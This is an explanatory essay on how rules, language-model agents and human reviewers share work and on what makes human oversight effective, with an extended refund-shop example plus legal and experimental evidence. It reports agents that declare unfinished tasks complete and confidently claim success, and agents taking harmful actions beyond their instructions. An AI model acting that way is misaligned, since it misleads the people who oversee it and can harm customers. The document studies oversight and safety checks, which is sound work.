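In both examples, the script departs from what its programmers intended. A rule can also work as intended and still be wrong for a whole group of people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to look for welfare recipients who had understated their income. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

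A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half and correctly report no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed income for six months and to owe money. The calculation will produce a false debt every time for anyone who works for part of the year and claims benefits for the rest. It gives the right answer for people with steady wages, so testing it on them would not have revealed the error.

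The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Officials had previously asked employers for pay details when records disagreed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with years-old payslips. The software's arithmetic was right, so a reviewer who checked only that would have approved the student's debt. To catch the error, someone had to ask whether average income was a fair substitute for actual income, or ask the student when she had worked.

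Agents often fail by declaring unfinished tasks complete. Yin and colleagues classified 75% of the six agents' failures on the altered sites as declaring the task finished when a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished on those sites had failed. *StressWeb* (2026), another test on altered websites, also warns of agents that stop early and confidently report success.

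The most damaging complication was the false success message. Agents faced it in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. A script that only waits for the word "Saved" would make the same mistake. But a programmer can add a check that reopens the record and compares it with the intended value. The script will then run this check every time, whereas an agent may check its work in one run and not in the next.

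Agents can also get stuck. In *StressWeb*, 58% of runs on normal sites contained the same action twice in a row, and this rose to about 96% under the most disruptive changes. A step limit handles this fairly well, but it doesn't catch an agent that refunds two glasses instead of one and writes a friendly letter saying that everything is settled. To notice that error, a clerk has to compare the refund with the customer's request.

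### Letting code set the order

Rules and models can share a job. The simplest way to combine them is a fixed workflow with model steps, in which the shop's code would call the model only to assess the customer's letter.

This prevents errors of sequence and scope, such as the model losing track and paying the same refund twice, or spending an hour repeating a click. It also makes the remaining errors easier to locate, because each model step has a known input and a single output that an engineer can test separately.

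The content of the model's output can still be wrong. If the model misreads "one glass" as "all the glasses", the code will pass the mistake to the payment system unless the designer has put a checkpoint in between. A person also has to handle requests that don't fit the code's sequence of steps. For example, a customer who writes about two orders in one letter needs two lookups, but the code may provide for only one.

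### Testing the model's output with rules

Code can also check the model's output before it is acted on. A schema formally describes the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. The shop's schema could require an existing order number, one of three decisions, and an amount in euros. If the output doesn't match, the program rejects it and prompts the model again. The Brazilian team used a schema this way to make its agent end each patient's case with a structured list instead of free text.

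If the six glasses cost €30, the refund for one is €5. The model can report that one glass is broken and leave the calculation to code, which removes arithmetic errors. The code can also refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid or repeats an earlier refund. After the payment, it can reread the record to confirm that the right amount went through, which would catch a false success message.

These checks cannot determine whether a stay in hospital excuses a late complaint. They can confirm that the customer reported one broken glass only if the form has a field for the number. The output "order 4711, part refund, €5" satisfies every rule even if all six glasses were broken. Because the checks remove only impossible answers, the errors that reach a reviewer are the ones that look most like correct work.

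In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) show what a strict check can achieve in a narrow field. They worked with a German manufacturer that adapts its existing robot-arm programs for each production line. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, edited the programs, and a validator made of fixed rules tested the results. The model was right about 99% of the time when replacing a value such as a speed. Its accuracy was about 91% when inserting an instruction, if it was allowed several attempts, and between 77% and 83% when reversing a whole movement.

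A validator like this makes repeated attempts useful because the program can discard the bad ones without involving a person. But Fares and Herbold could build it only because they chose the simplest and most standardised routines. A validator that can recognise every correct answer already contains much of the knowledge needed to produce the answer by rule, so complete checks are easiest to write for the tasks that least need a model.

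### Recording a procedure once and replaying it

A model can also help write the rules. In record and replay, a person or an agent carries out a task once, and software turns the recording into a reusable procedure that later cases follow without a model deciding each step. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general design that stores each recording at several levels, from exact clicks to a general plan, and attaches check functions that test whether the conditions for a step still hold.

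Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRPA*, built and measured such a system. An agent first completes one example of a task. A second model rewrites each action so that it no longer depends on position, changing "Click on item 2" to an instruction to find the editable field labelled "password". A third model turns the recording into a program with conditions and loops. The system then tests the program on this example and, one at a time, on two more. If the program fails, the agent shows how to finish the task, and the third model revises the program. The results below are for GPT-5 on a benchmark of 116 types of task on Android phones.

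| System | Success rate | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that decides every step | 74.1% | 8.6 minutes | 142,500 |
| Generated program alone | 70.7% | 2.7 minutes | 6,200 |
| Generated program, with the agent for task types it can't handle | 75.9% | 4.4 minutes | 30,600 |

Chen and colleagues tested one task of each type, so the gap between 74.1% and 75.9% amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance. The saving in tokens is far too large to be chance, though the table leaves out the tokens spent on building the programs. In a test with GPT-4.1, success fell from 51.7% to 32.5% when a model had to write the program without the agent's exploration.

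Replay removes much of the variation between runs, and it lets a person review a procedure once instead of reviewing every case, which would save the shop a lot of review work on its kettles. But the reviewer's decision then matters more, because a mistake in the procedure will affect every case of that type, as in Robodebt. Replay also requires knowing whether the recorded attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues' experiments used the benchmark to determine this, but a business has to rely on a person or a check that it trusts.

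The other weakness is outdated procedures. *REBASE* (2026) examines what happens when agents reuse recordings after an app has been updated. Fresh recordings raised the success rate by 45.6 points, but outdated ones left it 10.1 points lower than with no recording. In 62.2% of runs, the agent could still carry out a step that the update had broken, so it continued and noticed the problem about three steps later than it otherwise would have. This is the same failure as a script continuing with wrong data, except that a model wrote the procedure.

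A system that replays recorded steps therefore needs to check each one before running it. *DeltaReplay* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to replay a recorded step, adapt it or discard it. On tasks that closely matched a recording, the system needed less than half as many model calls per step as the same agent without recordings. When the researchers removed the options to discard a step and to check the screen first, its success rate fell to 45.5%, below that of the agent without recordings.

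In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) describe a system that stores each step of a procedure both as code and as a written instruction. If a programmed test shows that the code no longer fits the page, a model follows the instruction instead. The researchers recorded procedures on version 15.7 of GitLab, a platform for software developers, and reused them on two later versions. Compared with a fresh start on the new version, success changed by −1.7 points in one case and +0.6 points in the other. Other methods of reusing experience, which lacked such tests, lost 10.6 to 14.4 points.

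The results also show the difference between consistency and correctness. The system initially solved only 53.7% of a web benchmark's tasks, though replay retained 91.7% of those successes over three repetitions. The unsolved tasks would still need a person or a better agent.

### What companies do in practice

Companies that use agents mostly keep them under close control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results concern 86 systems from the survey that were in use or being piloted.

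In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent worked within a predefined sequence. One agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic tests. Among the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

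The teams also limit the damage an agent can do. One system for diagnosing technical faults can only read data and write reports, and an engineer decides what to do about the faults. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can notice errors before a customer does. Switching models can also break workflows tuned to the old model's behaviour, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one.

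Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate outputs, 74% rely on human review, 52% use another model as a judge, and 42% use rules. Many combine these methods. Pan and colleagues say fewer respondents use rules because customer support and compliance often call for judgement that a format check can't provide.

The sample is small and skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and interviewed teams whose systems had reached users, so abandoned projects are largely missing. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey can show that careful builders limit their agents and rely on reviewers, but it can't show that the reviewers find the errors.

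The survey also doesn't show that an agent was the right choice. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said that no meaningful basis for comparison existed. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but people who have already put an agent into service are likely to say so. The refund shop could easily make the comparison by running last month's requests through both the date rule and the model, then having a clerk judge the cases on which they disagree and a sample of those on which they agree.

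## What counts as human oversight

Most of the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey rely on human review, but that can mean very different arrangements. In the refund shop, a person could oversee the model in at least five ways:

- Approval before an action. The model proposes a €5 refund for the broken glass, and nothing happens until a clerk accepts or rejects it.
- Editing a draft. The model writes the letter and suggests an amount, and the clerk changes whatever she likes before sending both.
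- Watching with the power to stop. An agent pays refunds on its own while a clerk follows a live list and can halt it.
- Auditing afterwards. Every Friday, a clerk rereads 50 of the week's 7,000 decisions.
- Setting the rules in advance. A manager caps automatic refunds at €50 and blocks the agent from writing to the courier.

These arrangements differ mainly in which mistakes a person can still prevent. Approval and editing put the clerk in the loop, so she can stop a mistake before it reaches the customer. Editing also lets her correct it. If the model proposes refunding the whole €30 box when only €5 is due, she can change the amount. If she could only approve or reject the proposal, she would have to either overpay the customer or refuse the refund.

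The clerk is "on the loop" when she watches the system, which helps only if she can react before the money leaves. An audit happens after that point. The shop can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it will struggle to recover an overpayment. Audits are more useful for finding patterns, such as a model that mishandles every refund request for part of a box. A cap limits the size of each error but not the number of errors, so it would stop a wrong €500 refund but not repeated wrong €5 refunds.

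Whether all five count as oversight depends on the definition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. This includes reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters, so it covers audits and probably the manager's cap. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reserves the term for human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. That covers approval and editing but not audits and caps, so Green's criticism of human oversight doesn't apply to them.

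### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before generative models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and the table paraphrases their version.

| Level | What the computer does | In the refund shop |
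|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A clerk works without the model |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A menu of every possible decision |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | A shortlist of two decisions |
| 4 | Suggests one | Editing a draft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Approval before an action |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | Watching, with a delay before each payment |
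| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Watching a live list of payments |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Auditing a sample |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | An agent that mentions only the cases it finds unusual |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | Nobody checks anything |

The scale has no separate level for setting rules in advance. The manager's cap determines which level applies to each refund. Refunds up to €50 might go through at level 8, while larger ones wait for approval at level 5.

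Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also realised that a single number can't describe a whole system. They split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. In the broken glass example, these are fetching the order and the letter, comparing them with the policy, settling on €5, and paying. When a clerk approves each refund, only the decision and the payment are at level 5. If the model alone fetches and reads the documents, the first two functions are almost fully automated, and the clerk approves a conclusion without having seen the evidence for it.

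Agents fit these scales badly. A designer who uses the scales assigns each function a level and expects that level to stay fixed, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, including when to involve a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped by itself, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A refund agent that behaved this way might work at level 5 for one customer and level 7 for the next, without anyone at the shop having decided that it should.

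It is also unclear what a person's approval covers. Suppose the clerk accepts the agent's plan to settle the complaint about the glasses, and the agent then takes twelve actions without asking her again. She is at level 5 for the plan, but not for the individual actions. If the customer's photograph arrives halfway through and shows six broken glasses, the plan she accepted no longer fits the case.

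The levels describe who acts, but not how much damage an action can do. Looking up an order and paying out €500 can both happen at level 7. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated the consequences of a wrong action as a separate criterion for choosing a level. With an agent, the shop would have to apply that criterion to each tool, so that the agent can read records freely but needs approval before it pays.

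### Four conditions and three reviewers

A clerk can be at level 5 and still be useless. Sterz and colleagues, whose team combines law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and work out what a person needs in order to do that. They call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
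- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risks, her options and their consequences.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests such as those of the users.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

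Suppose the shop's reviewer has two buttons, "approve" and "flag". A flagged refund gets a note in the file but still goes out an hour later. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. The reviewer may know the policy and see at once that the model has refunded six glasses instead of one, but the customer will still get €30. If somebody reads the flags and corrects the model's instructions, the reviewer has some power over future cases. That makes her an auditor, but the shop shouldn't count her as a safeguard for the current refund.

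Suppose a model reads customers' complaint letters and proposes refunds. A colleague can refuse any refund but sees only the model's summary: one glass broken, customer in hospital at delivery, refund €5. If all six glasses were broken and the model misread the letter, the summary repeats the mistake and she has nothing to check it against. She has causal power but lacks epistemic access. She could catch a refund that doesn't match the summary, such as €50 for one glass, but a few lines of code could do that too. To catch errors in the summary itself, she needs to see the letter and the order record.

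A third reviewer has the letter, the record and a working "refuse" button, but the shop pays him 20 cents for each approval and nothing for a refusal. If he spends two minutes on each request, he earns at most €6 an hour. If he approves one every ten seconds, he earns €72. He may be conscientious, but the pay gives him an incentive not to have fitting intentions. Paying him the same for refusals would remove the incentive to approve, but he would still earn more by rushing.

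The same pressure can arise when no money is involved. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let wrong outputs pass to avoid explaining themselves. Conflicting roles can have a similar effect. If the clerk who checks refunds for fairness also has to keep the refund budget down, she has a reason to overlook wrongful refusals.

These three reviewers may all have self-control, but a clerk who handles 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day might not, since she has 29 seconds for each and almost all are fine. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. On this view, inattention can be the fault of the job rather than the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, therefore draws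 on research on job design. Designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but a motivating job could make good intentions more likely.

The conditions make it easier to rule a reviewer out than to confirm that she is effective. A reviewer without a "refuse" button is clearly ineffective. It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer with the button, the letter and a fixed salary knows enough. Sterz and colleagues define enough knowledge as what she needs to achieve her aims, so the shop can find out only by counting the errors she stops.

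### From approving to watching

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Its records show how people's oversight of an agent changes as they get used to it. According to an analysis Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

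Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand (in the loop) and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

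Users' interruptions of an AI agent are a rough measure of oversight. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for them, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching an error. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the default settings push beginners towards approval.

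Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets more interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its staff as a sign that they get better results with less effort. Both may be true, but if good oversight can involve either more or fewer interventions, their number doesn't measure its quality. Judging the quality of oversight would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes users missed, which Anthropic did not report.

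Experienced users who watch an agent instead of approving each command still oversee it, but they see a command during or after its run, if they are looking at all, rather than before. Programmers can often accept this because they can test code and compare versions before releasing anything. Anthropic expects the shift from approving to watching to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Refund clerks face a different problem because no test stage separates the agent from the customer, so a clerk who interrupts after a payment has only audited it.

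Anthropic argues from these results that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anything safer. It says regulators should instead focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from less friction, but its criterion is sound. It amounts to requiring both causal power and epistemic access.

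Anthropic's own data give some reason to doubt that users always meet this standard. When it examined tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

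### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act comes fairly close to that criterion. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

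Sterz and colleagues compare this list with their conditions. Being able to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and understanding the system gives them epistemic access. But the list mentions only the system's output and not its input, which the reviewer with the summary lacks. Little in the text corresponds directly to fitting intentions, so the list doesn't clearly rule out paying reviewers for each approval either.

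These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that came into force a week earlier and delayed them. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Annex III also covers credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, but probably not a system that handles refunds for household goods.

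Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan can have such an effect, but refusing a €5 refund almost certainly doesn't. Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve".

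The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee at the lender merely signs the refusal.

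In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a similar idea in its definition of a solely automated decision, which is one with no meaningful human involvement. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined, but the UK's data protection regulator had already written in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape the rule just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Green finds three elements in official documents that call for meaningful oversight. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its recommendation. The reviewer who can only flag refunds lacks the authority and the one with the summary lacks the information, but the reviewer paid per approval could meet all three requirements on paper.

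California's newest law is more specific about what the human reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive written notice, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

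How much this achieves depends on the meaning of "corroborate". An earlier version of the bill called for the reviewer to investigate independently, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the final text, the reviewer may use personnel files or witness interviews, but also the data that went into the system's output. Checking that data catches errors in how the system read it, but not errors in the data itself. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a picker because his scanner recorded long idle periods. A manager who checks the scanner log will find the same idle periods and can confirm the output. If the scanner was broken, she could have learned that only from the picker or a colleague.

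The law is also narrower than a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Employees can't sue under the new law themselves, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor has to enforce it.

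### Who benefits from the reviewer, and who gets the blame

Green believes that such requirements can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. Drawing on experiments in which people mostly failed to correct algorithms reliably, he argues that if people can't do what a policy requires, the policy makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability to the staff who operate it.

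The presence of a human decision-maker can become an argument for using an imperfect tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, which produces risk scores for criminal defendants, was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because they could exercise discretion. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a similar argument for software that helps decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county expected few unintended harms because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. Its claim was better supported than most, since one evaluation found that the workers overrode many of the software's errors.

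Green wants to replace this trust in individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

Sterz and colleagues respond that the evidence on human oversight is mixed and that critics shouldn't dismiss it before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. But Green doesn't want to abolish it either. They disagree mainly on what should happen while the evidence remains mixed. Green has the better case, at least for decisions that can take away people's liberty or jobs, because the agency, unlike the defendant, can test its reviewers before relying on them. A public review of every shop's refund software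 would be excessive, but a shop can still test whether its clerks notice errors before it treats them as a safeguard.

Green's concern about blame has a well-known precedent in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. She compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the person closest to the accident, absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators although a light in the control room had misled them into thinking that an open valve was closed.

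The reviewer who sees only the model's summary is in a similar position, because her name is on the incorrect refund. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she isn't morally responsible for an error she could not have noticed, and responsibility can be shared with the company that deployed the system. She could still be blamed, however, and Elish is concerned with who gets the blame rather than who deserves it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Overseers in this position may therefore sense how little they controlled, even if their employer disagrees.

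Sterz and colleagues think people who expect to answer for their decisions probably take more care, but the threat of blame helps only when a reviewer can see and change the outcome. For anyone else, it adds stress without preventing errors. Making the organization liable is more promising. Under SB 947, the employer pays the penalty. Once someone has shown that an automated system was used to discipline an employee, the employer also has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. That gives the company a reason to equip its reviewers properly, though it can still discipline the manager who signed the decision.

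## Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

A reviewer can have a working "refuse" button, all the documents and a fixed salary, and still let a wrong refund through. Premise 3 is that this happens rarely enough. Engineers and psychologists studied how people miss errors in automated work long before language models existed, and they found several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a rest break may help a tired clerk, but it won't help one who has forgotten the refund policy.

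### Why attention fails

Suppose a customer's letter mentions one broken glass and the model proposes a refund for all six. A clerk with automation bias reads both but approves the €30 refund, because she gives the proposal more weight than the letter. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on this tendency, many of them from aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

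Following wrong advice is an error of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system also missed, for example when the model doesn't mention that the shop has already refunded a customer and the clerk doesn't check. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so a clerk who also answers the phone is more at risk than one who only reviews refunds. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and training doesn't easily overcome either.

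Even people with nothing else to do stop noticing things after a while. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where operators mostly watched machines that ran themselves. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that automatic alarms have to do it. Managers often tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the refund clerk tick a box to confirm that she has read the letter would probably work no better.

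Declining vigilance mainly affects the clerk who watches a live list of payments. The clerk who approves each payment instead faces a new request every 29 seconds, and nearly all of them look alike. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The clerk starts to approve requests out of habit, including those that should be refused.

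When errors are rarer, reviewers catch a smaller share of them, even if they stay equally attentive. For example, an unusual amount might appear in half of the model's wrong proposals and in 5% of its right ones. If 100 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong, 50 wrong and 45 right ones have an unusual amount, so a proposal with an unusual amount is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If only ten are wrong, about five wrong and 50 right ones have an unusual amount, so a proposal with one is about ten times as likely to be right as wrong. A clerk who overturns a proposal only when she thinks it is probably wrong is behaving sensibly in both cases, but she will stop half of the errors in the first and none in the second. To catch the five errors, she would have to open the files for all 55 proposals with unusual amounts and find nothing wrong in 50 of them, and after a few weeks she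 might well stop opening files.

### One dangerous command in each session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent test of reviewers. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's commands in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic compared this automated check with human reviewers before making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

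A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not on what. Each tester worked in a prepared test environment and received the usual permission requests. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the automated check.

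The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
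| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For a company that already had the check, adding a human reviewer would raise the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Most of the commands that people caught were ones the check also caught. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own, so if their catches had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They stopped six, which suggests that the commands the check missed were harder for people too, although a difference of ten commands is small.

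The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner or more often. Even before they had time to tire of the requests, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so breaks and shorter shifts could prevent only a small share of the misses.

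In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission (an earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the experiment suggests that many users don't read the requests, and so do the steps users take to avoid them. Approval fatigue can lead users to stop reviewing commands altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

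The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans come up less often, describe the work in ordinary language, and can be compared with what the user wanted. Some rejections will reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors. But people who approve almost every action can still disagree with the system. In the refund shop, a clerk might likewise think harder about one proposed rule for partial refunds than about 200 partial refunds in a row.

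There are two reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic tested its own product, chose to publish the result and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. There are also no comparable false-alarm rates for the testers and the check. Either could have caught every dangerous command by blocking everything, so their catch rates are comparable only alongside the share of harmless commands each stopped. The nearest available figure is for an earlier version of the check, tested on different data. Anthropic reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 commands from employees' real work. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the testers.

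The artificial setting may matter most. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and professionals who suspect they are in a test environment have less reason to worry about a destructive command. They were also working on assigned tasks, so they couldn't compare a command with what they had intended, as real users can. The earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. According to Anthropic, in the cases it missed, the check usually flagged the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, knows whether that was meant to include overwriting the project's history. People may therefore add more than six catches in 1,053 when they supervise their own projects, at least if they read the approval request.

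Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, a model did the grading, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The earlier post described the check as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the experiment gives good reason to think such people are rare.

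### Errors in well-written text

Reviewers may not notice a mistake in a polite, well-organised letter, whereas a dangerous command looks unusual to someone who knows the programming language. Doctors are the main subjects of experiments on such letters, partly because many health systems already use language models to draft replies to patients' messages.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's life-threatening diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the diabetic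 emergency, and only one caught all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, depending on the error, sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. They may have softened the greeting or shortened a paragraph. An organization that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

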